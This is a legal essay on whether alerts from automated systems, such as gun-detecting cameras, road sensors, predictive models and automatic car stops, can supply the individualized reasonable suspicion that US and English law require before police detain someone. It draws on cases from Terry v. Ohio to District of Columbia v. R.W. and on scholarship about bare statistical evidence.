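# Can an automated system form the individualized suspicion that lawful detention requires?

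## What police must have before they detain someone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A police officer who makes someone stay put has seized that person, even if only for a few minutes. American courts allow such a detention only when the officer has reasonable suspicion, meaning an objective basis for suspecting that particular person of a crime. The judges who wrote that rule had a human observer in mind. Police now also act on the output of gunshot sensors, face-matching software, licence-plate readers, gun-detecting cameras and programs that forecast crime. Whether such output can supply all or part of the suspicion depends on exactly what the law requires.

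Suppose a camera over the entrance to a railway station flags a man in a grey coat. An officer on the concourse gets his picture on her phone with the words "possible weapon" under it. She had not noticed him before, and she sees nothing odd about him now. She orders him to stop and show his hands, and he does. What did she need at that moment for the order to be lawful?

### Conversation, stop, arrest

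An officer needs no grounds to walk up to anyone and ask a question, because the other person is free to leave. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court restated that a person whom the police approach without suspicion may ignore them and go about his business, and that his refusal to cooperate does not by itself justify detaining him.

Police need reasonable suspicion for an investigative stop, or Terry stop, which is a brief detention while an officer investigates. They need probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest. Courts have put no number on either standard, though the Supreme Court said in *Wardlow* that reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than showing that guilt is more likely than not. If the officer does not find probable cause during the stop, she must let the person go.

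A conversation becomes a stop when the officer restrains the person's liberty by physical force or a show of authority. The order at the station did that, so the constitutional question begins there. If the officer had only walked over and asked the man where he was heading, she would have needed no justification, whether or not she had an alert (any output of a detector, matcher or forecasting system that directs police to a person, vehicle or place). Much of what police do with alerts also needs no justification, such as looking more closely, driving past or starting a conversation.

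### What the detective in Cleveland knew

The Terry stop takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). On the afternoon of 31 October 1963, Martin McFadden, a plain-clothes detective who had patrolled the same part of downtown Cleveland for thirty years, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not later say precisely why he had noticed them. "They didn't look right to me at the time", he testified. He stood in a store entrance 300 to 400 feet away and watched.

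Terry and Chilton took turns walking down the street. Each would look in a store window, walk on a little, turn back, look in the same window again and confer with the other at the corner. They made roughly a dozen of these trips between them. A third man joined them briefly and left. After ten or twelve minutes, the two walked off in the direction he had gone, and McFadden, who by now suspected that they were planning a robbery, followed them. He found all three together outside a store, identified himself and asked their names. They mumbled something. He grabbed Terry, spun him around, patted down his overcoat and felt a pistol. Chilton was carrying a revolver, and the third man was unarmed.

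In upholding Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon, the Court set out what an officer must show. He must point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, reasonably warrant the intrusion. A judge then asks whether the facts available to the officer at the moment of the seizure would lead a person of reasonable caution to think the action appropriate. Neither good faith nor an "inarticulate" hunch is enough. The action must also be justified when it begins and stay within the scope of whatever justified it. The search therefore had to be justified by what McFadden knew before he found the pistol.

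*Terry* ruled on the pat-down for weapons, which requires reason to believe that the person is armed and dangerous. In a footnote, the Court left open whether police may seize someone for questioning on less than probable cause, so the decision did not settle the lawfulness of what is now called a *Terry* stop. Later decisions allowed these brief investigative stops, and by 2000 the justices were describing *Terry* itself as having approved them.

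McFadden could not explain his first glance, but he did not need to, because he did not seize anyone based on it. He used it to decide where to look, then spent ten minutes gathering facts he could describe to a judge. A camera alert could replace that glance without raising any difficulty. If the officer at the station had followed the man in the grey coat and seen the outline of a gun, she would have had facts of her own. But she had only the alert when she gave her order, so the order's lawfulness depends on whether the alert counts as a fact and how much weight it carries.

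### The particular person and the whole picture

*Terry* left the amount and kind of suspicion required rather vague. The formula courts now quote comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cortez* (1981). In that case, Border Patrol officers in Arizona had repeatedly found tracks of groups crossing thirty miles of desert to a point on Highway 86. One shoeprint with a V-shaped pattern kept recurring, and the officers took it to belong to a guide, whom they named "Chevron". They inferred that he travelled at night, because the tracks ran into obstacles that anyone would have avoided in daylight, and the dates suggested that he chose clear nights near weekends. They also inferred from the size of the groups that a large enclosed vehicle picked them up, and from the direction of the last few yards of tracks that it came from the east and returned there.

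On the first clear night after three days of rain, two officers parked 27 miles east of the pickup point. They estimated that a round trip from there would take about an hour and a half. 15 to 20 vehicles passed them heading west between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., but only two were of the right type. One, a pickup truck with a camper shell, went by at 4:30 and came back at 6:12. The officers stopped it. The passenger was wearing the chevron-soled shoes, and six people who had entered the country illegally were in the back.

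The Court held that officers must have "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting the person they stop. It divided this into two requirements. First, officers must consider all the circumstances, including police reports and the known habits of certain kinds of offender. A trained officer may draw inferences from these that other people would miss. Second, this assessment must lead them to suspect the particular individual they stop. The justices added that the process deals in probabilities rather than "hard certainties".

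Before they saw the truck, the officers in *Cortez* had settled on something close to a written rule. They would stop a large enclosed vehicle if it made a particular round trip during certain hours on a certain night. The Court did not object to a prediction based on recorded data, at least where the data concerned one guide's habits and the description was narrow enough that one vehicle fitted it.

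*Wardlow* shows how little evidence police may need to stop someone. In September 1995 eight Chicago officers in four cars drove into an area known for heavy drug dealing. A man holding an opaque bag looked towards them and ran. Two officers caught him, and one squeezed the bag, which held a loaded handgun. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. The majority said that presence in a high-crime area is not enough on its own, but that officers may take the location into account, and that unprovoked flight suggests wrongdoing but does not prove it. Justice Stevens, writing for the other four justices, agreed that there should be no fixed rule about flight. He listed ordinary reasons for running, such as catching a bus or avoiding a bore, and found that the officer's brief testimony was not enough to support suspicion.

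The majority conceded that people flee from police for innocent reasons, but said the law of stops "accepts the risk that officers may stop innocent people". It said it relied on common sense because courts had no empirical studies of what suspicious behaviour predicts and could not demand scientific certainty where none existed. That reason is weaker for a machine such as a gun-detecting camera, because someone can count how often it is wrong.

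One of the leading cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), began with an alert from a machine. The Border Patrol had laid magnetic sensors along back roads that smugglers used to get around a checkpoint. One January afternoon in 1998, agent Clinton Stoddard heard by radio that a sensor had been triggered. The timing interested him because agents were about to leave the area for a shift change. A colleague had also told him that some weeks earlier the same sensor had led to a minivan whose occupants were throwing out bundles of marijuana. Stoddard drove towards the signal, and a second sensor report gave him the vehicle's direction. He met a minivan, which slowed sharply. The driver sat rigid and did not look at him.

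Stoddard followed the van. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, recounted that the children in the back began to wave together in an odd, mechanical way, on and off for four or five minutes, and that their knees were high, as if their feet rested on cargo. The van turned off at the last place where it could avoid the checkpoint. It was registered to an address near the border, in a neighbourhood notorious for smuggling. Stoddard stopped the van, the driver agreed to a search, and Stoddard found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

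The appeals court had given no weight to several of these observations that had an easy innocent explanation. Rehnquist rejected this as "divide-and-conquer analysis". A driver who slows down and stares ahead may be unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway but unusual on a dirt road in the desert, so a judge has to weigh all the facts together. Lawyers call this rule the totality of the circumstances. The courts in *Arvizu* did not have to decide whether the sensor reports alone would have justified the stop, because Stoddard had gathered much more evidence before he made it.

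### *District of Columbia v. R.W.*

In April 2026 the justices returned to the rule in a case that began around 2 a.m. one night in February 2023, when a dispatcher sent Officer Clifford Vanterpool to an address in Washington to look for a "suspicious vehicle". Nobody established in court why the vehicle was suspicious or who had said so. As Vanterpool pulled into the parking lot, two people got out of a car, looked at him and ran, leaving a rear door open. The car began to back out with the door still open. Vanterpool parked behind it, drew his gun and told the driver, a fifteen-year-old whom the courts call R.W., to put his hands up. The ignition showed damage typical of car theft, and a check of the plate confirmed that the car was stolen.

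R.W. asked the trial judge to exclude everything the police found after ordering him to raise his hands. The judge refused, citing the dispatch, the companions' flight, the hour and the reversing car, and gave him a year's probation. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed. In *In re R.W.*, Judge Shanker (2025) considered each of the four facts and removed two from the analysis.

Shanker gave the dispatch no weight because the government had offered no information about its source or reliability. If a bare message could count, Shanker reasoned, an officer with no grounds for a stop could create them by passing his hunch to a colleague. A judge who assumed that the dispatcher must have known something would be giving up the independent check that the Fourth Amendment requires. The message was also vague enough to fit almost any car. Shanker discounted the other passengers' flight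 because a passenger may run for reasons of his own, such as carrying a gun or being out past curfew, and nothing tied R.W. to the runners except that they had been sitting in the same car. The remaining facts, the late hour and a car that had moved a few feet, were not enough to justify detaining R.W.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026) reversed this ruling in a short unsigned opinion, on the preliminary papers and without oral argument. The justices wrote that the lower court had violated *Arvizu* by "excising" the dispatch and the flight, and accused it of "pretending that the most revealing aspect of the encounter did not happen". They thought the companions' flight cast suspicion on R.W. too, because people in a car are often engaged in a common enterprise. They did not decide whether that would have been enough, because R.W. had then reversed the car with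 a door open. Most drivers whose passengers suddenly ran off, they reasoned, would check the doors first. R.W. might not have noticed the open door, as Shanker had suggested, but the justices held that reasonable suspicion need not rule out innocent explanations.

Justice Sotomayor would have declined to hear the case, and Justice Jackson dissented. Jackson wrote that any readable opinion has to go through the facts one at a time and give some of them no weight, and that the majority itself had left out the make of the car and the colour of the runners' clothes. She granted that "excised" was a poor choice of word but did not think it reflected an error of method.

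Jackson has a point, since a judge who considers a fact and gives it no weight finds the same amount of suspicion as one who refuses to consider it. But the majority had a point too. What the passengers' flight revealed about R.W. depended on what he did next, so a judge could not decide how much weight to give it before considering the open door. The ruling may have a considerable practical effect, since Courthouse News, in *Justices back DC cop in reasonable suspicion rift*, counted four federal appeals courts and three state supreme courts that had allowed judges to exclude a fact from the analysis.

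The dispatch is the important part of *R.W.* for machine alerts, and the decision is least clear about it. An alert of unknown accuracy is much like a radio message of unknown origin. After *R.W.*, a judge may not discard an alert merely because it would prove little on its own. The justices did not say whether she may still discard it because no one has shown where it came from or how often such alerts are right. They described Vanterpool as "already on alert" from the call, which suggests that the call counted for something, but they never answered Shanker's argument about reliability. Jackson took their silence to mean that they did not dispute that argument, though lower courts could read the opinion either way.

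### How a stop comes before a judge

All of these defendants were trying to keep evidence out of a criminal case. American judges usually examine a stop when a defendant asks them to suppress evidence, that is, to exclude it because police obtained it through an unlawful stop or search. The government must then justify the stop, so the officer has to testify and give reasons.

In each of these cases, the police found evidence of a crime: McFadden found a pistol, the Arizona officers found the people in the camper, Stoddard found marijuana, the Chicago officers found a handgun, and Vanterpool found a stolen car. A person whom the police stop, search and release has no trial and no evidence to suppress. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Terry* that excluding evidence cannot deter police who have no interest in prosecuting, and that it would not end the "wholesale harassment" of which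 minority groups complained.

Someone whom police detain unlawfully can sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. However, officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke a rule that earlier court decisions had clearly established. A person detained because of a new kind of alert may find no earlier decision close enough to his case. The damages for a ten-minute detention are also seldom worth a lawyer's time, and he may never learn that there was an alert.

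Suits against a whole policy can reach further, because cities do not share the officers' immunity. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a class action over stop and frisk, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin found that New York police had made 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012, and that 88 per cent of them had ended with neither an arrest nor a summons. Hardly any of those stops would otherwise have come before a judge. Judges will likewise see mostly the alerts that turned out to be right, which are a poor sample for assessing a system's reliability.

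### Three things a machine might do

Whether an automated system can form the suspicion involves three separate questions, about observing, inferring and detaining. In Cleveland, McFadden saw two men look repeatedly into a window, inferred that they were planning a robbery, and acted on that suspicion by taking hold of Terry.

An automated system's possible role in a detention raises three questions: whether a machine can supply a fact, whether it can infer from the facts that a particular person is suspicious, and whether it can hold the suspicion and order the detention, so that the officer who carries it out need not suspect anyone. The road sensors in *Arvizu* supplied a fact, though the case also involved much human observation. The justices have given officers considerable room to draw inferences. In *Cortez* they relied on the officers' training, and in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), where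 a deputy assumed that a truck's registered owner was driving it, they held that common sense was enough. But in both cases a person drew the inference.

Current and prospective systems bear on these questions differently. Detectors register an event or an object, such as a gunshot or a gun in a camera's view. Courts have ruled on stops that followed gunshot-sensor alerts. Identifiers compare a face or a number plate with a stored list and report a possible match. Forecasters use past data to estimate which people or places are likely to be involved in crime. Language models can apply the legal test itself to a description of the facts and return a judgment on whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion.

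Detectors and identifiers mainly provide facts, while a forecaster's score is an inference. A model that applies the legal test takes over the judgment that, under *Terry*, is expected from an officer on the street and later from a judge. In *Cortez*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "the detaining officers" must have the basis for suspicion. In 1981, only officers could have had that basis, so the phrase may state a requirement or only describe how policing worked then.

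## Whether a person must hold the suspicion

Lawyers use the word "suspicion" to mean either a state of mind, such as McFadden's belief that the men at the store window were planning a robbery, or a legal standard that a set of facts can meet whatever anyone thinks of them. If a lawful stop requires the state of mind, a person has to supply it, because a camera system has no mind. If it requires only facts that meet the standard, a stop might be lawful even though nobody suspected anyone.

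### Motive, belief and knowledge

American courts mostly take the second view. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whren et al. v. United States* (1996). Plain-clothes vice officers in Washington grew suspicious of a truck that sat at a stop sign for more than twenty seconds while its driver looked down into his passenger's lap. When they turned back towards it, the truck turned right without signalling and sped off. The officers caught up with it at a red light, and Officer Ephraim Soto walked over, supposedly to warn the driver about his driving. He saw two large bags of what looked like crack cocaine in the passenger's hands.

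The defendants accepted that Soto had probable cause to believe the driver had broken traffic rules. They argued that the traffic warning was a pretext, which had some support in police regulations that let plain-clothes officers in unmarked cars enforce traffic law only against violations that immediately threatened other people. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, held that the officers' real purpose did not matter. "Subjective intentions play no role in ordinary, probable-cause Fourth Amendment analysis", he wrote. The Court applied the same rule to an arrest in *Arkansas v. Sullivan* (2001). In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), it applied the rule to officers who had entered a house without a warrant to stop a fight, holding that it made no difference whether they went in to help the injured or to make arrests.

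Scalia's reasoning covered an officer's beliefs as well as his motives. He quoted an earlier ruling that an officer's action can be lawful even if he lacks the state of mind that its legal justification assumes, as long as the circumstances objectively justify it. One of his examples was a 1973 case in which an officer searched a man he had arrested, without fearing him or suspecting that he was armed. The arrest alone authorised that search, so the example gives only limited support. But the ruling he quoted is worded broadly, and the *Terry* test, which requires less than probable cause, is also objective.

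Suppose the alert at the railway station had included a clear picture of a pistol grip at the man's waistband, and the officer had mistaken it for an umbrella handle but stopped him anyway because her sergeant was watching. An American judge could uphold the stop if a reasonable officer would have thought the object was likely a gun, even though nobody actually suspected the man. A machine's inability to believe anything therefore doesn't by itself prevent a lawful stop.

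American law does not require a particular motive or belief, but it still seems to require that someone in the police know the facts, though not necessarily the officer who makes the stop. Soto, for example, had seen the truck turn without signalling. None of these decisions upheld an action based on facts that no officer involved knew, and under *Terry* courts judge a seizure by the facts available to the officer when she makes it. In a 2020 gunshot-sensor case summarised by the legal research site Midpage, a federal appeals court refused to treat an officer as knowing details from emergency calls that nobody had broadcast to him.

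### Acting on another officer's grounds

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, an officer may act on suspicion that other officers have formed and passed on. The doctrine owes much to a Wyoming burglary case. In November 1964 someone broke into a bar and a hardware store in Saratoga. The next day Sheriff Ogburn, acting on a tip, swore before a justice of the peace that Harold Whiteley and Jack Daley had broken into the bar. He obtained a warrant and put out a statewide radio bulletin. It gave the men's names, birth dates and tattoos, the car they were probably driving, and the dates on some stolen coins, but no reason for suspecting them. A patrolman in Laramie arrested both men that night, and officers found the coins in their car.

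In *Whiteley v. Warden, Wyoming State Penitentiary* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should have excluded the evidence. Sheriff Ogburn had sworn only to his conclusion and had not mentioned the tip, so the justice of the peace had no basis for his own judgment. Wyoming argued that the Laramie police had reasonably trusted the bulletin. Justice Harlan agreed that they were entitled to act on it, but held that a sheriff who lacks probable cause cannot make an arrest legal by getting other officers to carry it out.

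Harlan also considered what the Laramie officers had learned themselves. The car and the two men matched the bulletin, and Whiteley had given a false name. Harlan wrote that this showed, at most, that the sheriff or his informant knew the men and what they drove. None of it connected them with the burglary. Similarly, an officer who checks that a man is the one in an alert's photograph confirms that she has found the right person but learns nothing about whether the alert was correct.

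*Whiteley* concerned arrests, and the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to stops in *United States v. Hensley* (1985). Two armed men had robbed a tavern in St. Bernard, Ohio, and six days later an informant told Officer Davis that Hensley had driven the getaway car. Davis sent nearby departments a flyer saying that Hensley was wanted for investigation of the robbery. It gave the date and place of the crime but none of Davis's evidence. Police in Covington, Kentucky, read it aloud at every shift change for a week. Covington officers then stopped Hensley's car while a dispatcher was still checking whether there was a warrant, and one of them saw the butt of a revolver under the passenger seat.

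The appeals court thought the stop unlawful, partly because the Covington officers had known about the flyer but not about the information behind it. Justice O'Connor, for a unanimous Court, reversed. Under her opinion a stop based on a flyer or bulletin is lawful on these conditions:

1. The police who issued it had reasonable suspicion, based on articulable facts.
2. An officer reading it objectively would understand it to justify the stop.
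3. The stop is not significantly more intrusive than one the issuing department could have made.

If the issuer had no reasonable suspicion, the stop violates the Fourth Amendment, even if the other officers relied on the message reasonably. Those officers may have a good-faith defence if the detained person sues them. The flyer also cannot give any officer extra powers. Davis had asked other departments to pick Hensley up and hold him, but O'Connor declined to approve that request because holding him until the St. Bernard police came might have taken too long for a *Terry* stop.

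Her reasons were practical. Officers have to act quickly and cannot cross-examine one another about every bulletin, and suspects move from one department's territory into another's. The doctrine postpones that examination. Davis, who had interviewed the informant, testified at the hearing on whether to suppress the guns. The trial judge found the informant credible because she had described the robbery in great detail and had admitted playing a minor part in it.

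O'Connor drew on the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *United States v. Robinson* (1976), which concerned a stop ordered by radio. The prosecution there argued that courts should accept such stops without proof of any factual basis for the call, and the judges refused. A dispatcher who had no grounds, they wrote, "could not create justification simply by relaying a direction". Shanker made the same argument about the dispatch in *R.W.*

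### Software as the issuer

Could a program send the bulletin? Officers already act on messages from computers. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Principles of Probable Cause and Reasonable Suspicion*, a guide to California law, includes databases among the "official channels" through which grounds for a stop may reach an officer, and warns that prosecutors may have to prove that the information was accurate or reliable. But a police database mostly returns what a person entered, whereas when a gun-detecting camera sends an alert straight to an officer's phone, no person involved in sending it has seen the suspect.

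The argument for treating the software as an issuer runs as follows.

1. An officer may stop someone on a message that omits its grounds, provided the issuer had facts amounting to reasonable suspicion (*Hensley*).
2. Whether facts amount to reasonable suspicion is an objective matter, so the issuer does not have to believe anything (*Whren*).
3. When the alert went out, the system had recorded facts, such as frames of video, that would justify the stop.
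4. Facts in a police system belong to the police as much as facts in an officer's memory do.
5. The stop is therefore lawful, even if nobody had looked at the video.

Someone who rejects that conclusion can reason from the same cases.

1. *Hensley* allows an officer to borrow a suspicion that the police who issued the bulletin "possessed".
2. To possess it, a person must have known the facts and connected them with the suspect. *Whren* excuses bad motives and perhaps missing beliefs, but it does not excuse ignorance.
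3. Courts tolerate the second officer's ignorance because a first officer has already weighed the evidence and can be made to explain it.
4. A program cannot take the witness stand.
5. An alert is therefore information for the officer to weigh, like a tip, and she cannot borrow a suspicion from it.

The main disagreement is over whether unwatched recordings count as police knowledge. If everything in police storage counted, a prosecutor could defend almost any stop by searching the archive afterwards for something incriminating. A defender of the software can fairly reply that the alert came before the stop and that a log can show which frames triggered it, so nobody is assembling a justification in hindsight. The objection about testimony is also weaker than it looks, because a judge can examine a video frame herself, while she could not examine the memory of Davis's informant.

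These replies work only if the court has something to examine. If the only record is a score of 0.93 and the label "weapon", the court has a conclusion without its grounds, which is what Ogburn gave the justice of the peace. Figures on how often such scores are right might fix this, but they would be evidence about the system, not a reason anyone had for suspecting the man. *Whiteley* and *Hensley* both involved human issuers, so neither decides whether software can be one. At most, they suggest that software might count as an issuer when its records contain facts a judge can assess for herself.

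A prosecutor might instead say the issuer was the commander who set the system to send an alert whenever the score passed 0.9. The commander is a person and can testify, but he knew only the rule and had never heard of the man in the grey coat. The officers in *Cortez* also had a rule, but they saw for themselves that the truck fitted it.

### The arresting officer's own mind

Judges in England and Northern Ireland look first at the arresting officer. In December 1985 a detective constable in Northern Ireland arrested Gerard O'Hara in connection with a murder. A superior had told the constable at a briefing that O'Hara was involved, and had ordered the arrest. The statute allowed a constable to arrest a person "whom he has reasonable grounds for suspecting" of involvement in terrorism.

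O'Hara sued and lost. His counsel had chosen not to cross-examine the constable about the briefing, and the trial judge inferred from rather scanty evidence that it must have included enough detail to justify suspicion. The House of Lords' *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996) accepted that inference, but the judges rejected the police's further argument that the order was sufficient by itself. Everyone agreed that a bare request from a colleague of equal or lower rank would not give a constable reasonable grounds. Lord Steyn could not see why a superior's rank should make any difference, in a passage that the Court of Appeal's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008) quotes. The statute made the constable individually responsible for the arrest, and an order gave him no information about O'Hara.

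Steyn also dealt with the situation in *Hensley*, where a colleague has good grounds but has not passed them on. He held such an arrest unlawful. He conceded that a strong policy argument supported the opposite rule, but thought the words of the statute ruled it out.

The police had relied on a 1984 decision that a superior's order could be enough. That case arose under an older statute, which let a constable arrest anyone he suspected of being a terrorist and did not mention reasonable grounds. When the law requires only honest suspicion, an order from a trusted superior can produce it, and presumably a trusted machine could too. In *O'Hara*, the constable also needed reasonable grounds for his suspicion, and those grounds had to be in his own mind.

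Lord Hope said that an officer may base his suspicion on what others tell him, including anonymous information and information that later proves false, and that he need not know everything his team knows. But he must first have "equipped himself with sufficient information". In *Raissi*, a detective arrested a man ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 on suspicion of involvement in them, and the man spent four and a half days in custody. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the detective could not justify the arrest by saying that his superiors probably had more evidence than they had shared with him.

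The English courts have applied this to computer records. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police* (2001), a routine check on a car brought up a warning that an occupant might have a firearm. The Litigation Letter's *Wrongful Arrest* recounts that officers arrested a passenger but found no weapon. The trial judge ruled for the passenger because the police had not shown that whoever made the entry had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal reversed. It held that an officer can never be a "mere conduit" for somebody else, so an instruction alone is not enough, but an apparently responsible entry on the computer can give him grounds of his own.

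American judges thus check what evidence the sender of a message had, while English judges check what the message told the officer who acted on it. If a bulletin says only "stop Hensley" and its author has excellent evidence, the stop can be lawful in the United States, but an English arrest based only on that bulletin would be unlawful. If a computer entry contains a detailed and plausible accusation with no evidence to support it, an English arrest may be lawful, but an American stop that depends on it is not. The English cases here all concern arrests, but the main English power to stop and search also depends on a constable's reasonable grounds for suspicion.

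Under the English rule, a convincing but false machine alert protects the officer who acts on it, and a recent ruling leaves the detained person with few others to sue. In the High Court case *Gary Wimblett v The Chief Constable of Lancashire Constabulary* (2026), a Lancashire constable had listed Wimblett on the Police National Computer as wanted, "with power of arrest". Police in Torquay arrested him and held him for about sixteen hours, and the case against him later came to nothing. He sued the Lancashire force. Mrs Justice Dias held that the notice was not an order, because the arresting officer still had to decide for himself. An officer who only supplies information is liable for the arrest only if he lied or was in some similar way wilfully at fault. A program cannot be dishonest, so on this approach a claimant would need to find a person who knew that the alerts were misleading.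 The judges in *Hough* suggested that an officer who makes a baseless entry might be liable for negligence, but they did not decide the point.

Dias treated direct orders differently. Someone who orders an arrest and leaves the arresting officer no choice has in effect made the arrest himself, and good faith will not protect him. A police force that required its officers to obey every alert might be in the same position.

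A bare machine instruction might, in one respect, be a better basis for suspicion than a superior's order. An inspector can want a man arrested for any number of reasons, so his order gives the constable no idea what the man has done. An alert from a camera that detects only guns implies that the person has one, and an officer who knows what the camera detects and how often it is right has learned something about the suspect. Lord Hope said that the source and context of information matter. But the officer must know this about the system before she acts. If a program flags people for many different reasons without showing which one applies, its alert gives her no more basis for suspicion than the inspector's order.

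### Three stops

If the officer's phone shows only the face of the man in the grey coat and the words "stop this man", she does not know what he is supposed to have done, so she hardly suspects him of anything. If an operator in a control room saw a gun on the video and sent the message, the operator suspected the man, *Hensley* covers the stop, and the operator can testify as Davis did. If nobody watched the video, nobody suspected the man, and the prosecution must persuade the judge that software can be an issuer. The officer can then testify only that she received a message. An engineer can produce the log and explain how the system works, but he never knew anything about this man. Under the reasoning in *O'Hara*, the stop fails even if an operator sent the message, unless the officer knows enough about the system to have grounds of her own.

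Now suppose that the phone shows her a frame from the video, with an object outlined at the man's waist and the words "possible handgun". She looks at it, thinks the object is a gun and orders him to stop. She now holds the suspicion herself. A defence lawyer can ask her what she saw in the picture, and the judge can look at it too. She no longer needs the collective knowledge doctrine, because the system has shown her the evidence, as an informant with a photograph would. But this depends on the picture being good enough. If it is too dark to make out and she relies on the caption, she is again trusting the system's conclusion.

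If the officer goes after the man without really looking at the picture, an English judge would want to know whether she had formed any suspicion of her own, and on what grounds. An American judge could disregard her beliefs, but would still have to decide whether facts on a screen she barely glanced at were available to her.

The third stop involves no officer. In *Automated Seizures*, an essay on self-driving cars, Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, pointed out that cars that run on artificial intelligence and are connected to the internet and to one another may be subject to automated stops. People were already discussing such stops as a desirable policing tool, she wrote. Police have so far had to improvise. In 2018, according to Quartz's *California cops invented a new maneuver to pull over sleeping Tesla drivers*, highway patrol officers came across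 a speeding Tesla whose driver did not respond to lights or sirens. Believing that Autopilot was driving, they pulled in front and gradually slowed until the car stopped behind them. Autopilot helped stop the car, but the officers had seen the speeding and the unresponsive driver, and they decided to make the stop.

Suppose instead that a roadside police device measures a car at thirty miles an hour over the limit and sends it a command to pull over. Stopping a car and detaining the people in it is a seizure, as O'Connor noted in *Hensley*. At that moment no officer knows that the car exists. A judge who applied the objective view strictly would uphold the stop, because speeding gives probable cause and nobody's beliefs matter. A judge who thinks that some person must possess the facts would not, because no officer has even seen the reading on a screen. An officer who arrives ten minutes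 later may smell alcohol, but that comes too late to justify the seizure. She cannot explain why the car was stopped, so the defence could question only the people who set up, calibrated or maintained the device. If an English power depends on a constable's own grounds, no constable has exercised it here. European law separately limits fully automated decisions.

The answer changes if a detective has listed the car's number plate because a witness saw the car leave a robbery, and the system stops the car when it recognises the plate. The detective suspected someone and can testify to his reasons, and the system only relayed his bulletin and carried out the stop.

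Legislators could also try to make suspicion unnecessary. Pearl (2022) lists six possible responses to the problems self-driving cars create for police, from least to most extreme. The third is to require people who use fully autonomous cars to give implied consent to traffic stops without suspicion.

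## What makes suspicion individualized

*Cortez* requires suspicion to concern the particular person whom the police stop, no matter who holds it. Judges often repeat this rule but have never really defined it. It causes little trouble when an officer has watched the suspects himself, as in *Terry*. It is harder to apply when police know something incriminating about a group but nothing more about the member they stop.

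In *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020), Emily Berman, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines an officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight. The officer runs the plate and learns that a predictive model, which is right 80 per cent of the time, rates the car as likely to be carrying drugs. She opens the trunk and finds them. The traffic offence justified the stop, but the search required probable cause. Berman thinks the prediction did not supply it and would not have done so at any level of accuracy. She takes the same view of investigative stops.

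### Three meanings of the word

On the strictest reading, suspicion is individualized only if the evidence applies to this person and nobody else, as when a witness knows the robber by name. Few stops would meet this standard. The Chicago officers in *Wardlow* would have had the same grounds for stopping anyone who ran from that street holding an opaque bag, and a second camper making the same night-time round trip would have matched the description in *Cortez*. A fact can also apply to only one person without giving any reason to suspect him. For example, the man in the grey coat may be the only person in the station with his fingerprints.

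On a looser reading, suspicion is individualized if the evidence shows that this person is more likely to be guilty than the people around him. Berman's car meets this test if the model flags few other cars. But the result depends on the comparison group. A reliable study finding drugs in 60 per cent of the rooms at one college distinguishes that college's rooms from rooms elsewhere, but not from one another.

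"Individualized" may also mean that the suspicion must arise from something the person did. The driver in *Arvizu* turned off at the last place where he could avoid the checkpoint, and R.W. reversed his car with a door hanging open. The conduct can be legal, such as wearing a heavy coat on a hot day, in one of Berman's examples. In her car example, a prediction based on the car's recent journeys would meet this test because it uses somebody's conduct, but one based on the owner's age and address would not. The officer at the roadside probably doesn't know which information the model used.

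### Gatecrashers, prisoners and a dormitory

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about bare statistics since the 1970s, mostly with trials in mind. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators but only 499 tickets sold. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in without paying, which is normally all a civil claimant has to prove. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a suit against a spectator chosen at random. Berman reports that judges routinely refuse even to let a jury consider such evidence.

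The law professor Charles Nesson imagined twenty-five prisoners exercising in a yard. One of them runs and hides, and the other twenty-four kill a guard. The only witness is too far away to recognise anybody. If the prosecutor charges one of the twenty-five, the chance that he took part is 96 per cent, but most people still think a jury should not convict him on that figure alone.

A stop is much less serious than a conviction, however. Suppose the killing took place in the walled yard of a bar, and the police arrive while all twenty-five customers are still there. Few people would object if the officers briefly kept everyone there to look for blood on their clothes. Somebody has certainly committed a murder in that yard, and a brief detention may show who. So some of the unease about the prison yard probably comes from the punishment that would follow, and the unease does not fully apply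 to a stop of a few minutes.

Orin Kerr, another law professor, applied the puzzle to police searches, using the example of a college dormitory where most rooms are known to contain drugs to argue against putting a number on probable cause. In a version by the law professor Jane Bambauer, a reliable study has found drugs in 60 per cent of the dormitory rooms at Harvard, and the police ask a judge for a warrant to search one of them. Bambauer concedes that the judge would refuse, even though lawyers generally put probable cause below "more likely than not". If an officer swears instead that she smelled marijuana outside that door, the judge will probably sign. The smell may well be weaker evidence than the study, since it could have drifted from next door or come in on a visitor's jacket.

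The natural objection to the dormitory warrant is that nobody can say why the police chose this room over the one beside it. That objection doesn't fully apply to the 80 per cent car. The model scored that car higher than others because of data about the car or its owner, which is a reason of sorts for choosing it. To reject the search, Berman has to show what is wrong with that reason.

### Why accuracy might not be enough

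Berman accepts that a method of choosing suspects has to be reasonably accurate. But she thinks requiring individualized suspicion also protects a person's dignity and autonomy and gives him a fair procedure, in which the government must explain its actions and he can dispute the explanation. She argues that a probability, however high, cannot provide these protections.

Much of her case depends on whether misleading evidence calls for an explanation. If smoke and the smell of marijuana come from behind a door and the police find no marijuana in the room, something unusual must have happened. If they entered only because 60 per cent of rooms contain drugs, a room without drugs needs no explanation, because it is one of the other 40 per cent. The philosopher Martin Smith says that evidence of the first sort provides "normic" support, meaning that the belief would be true in a normal world,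 so an error calls for an explanation.

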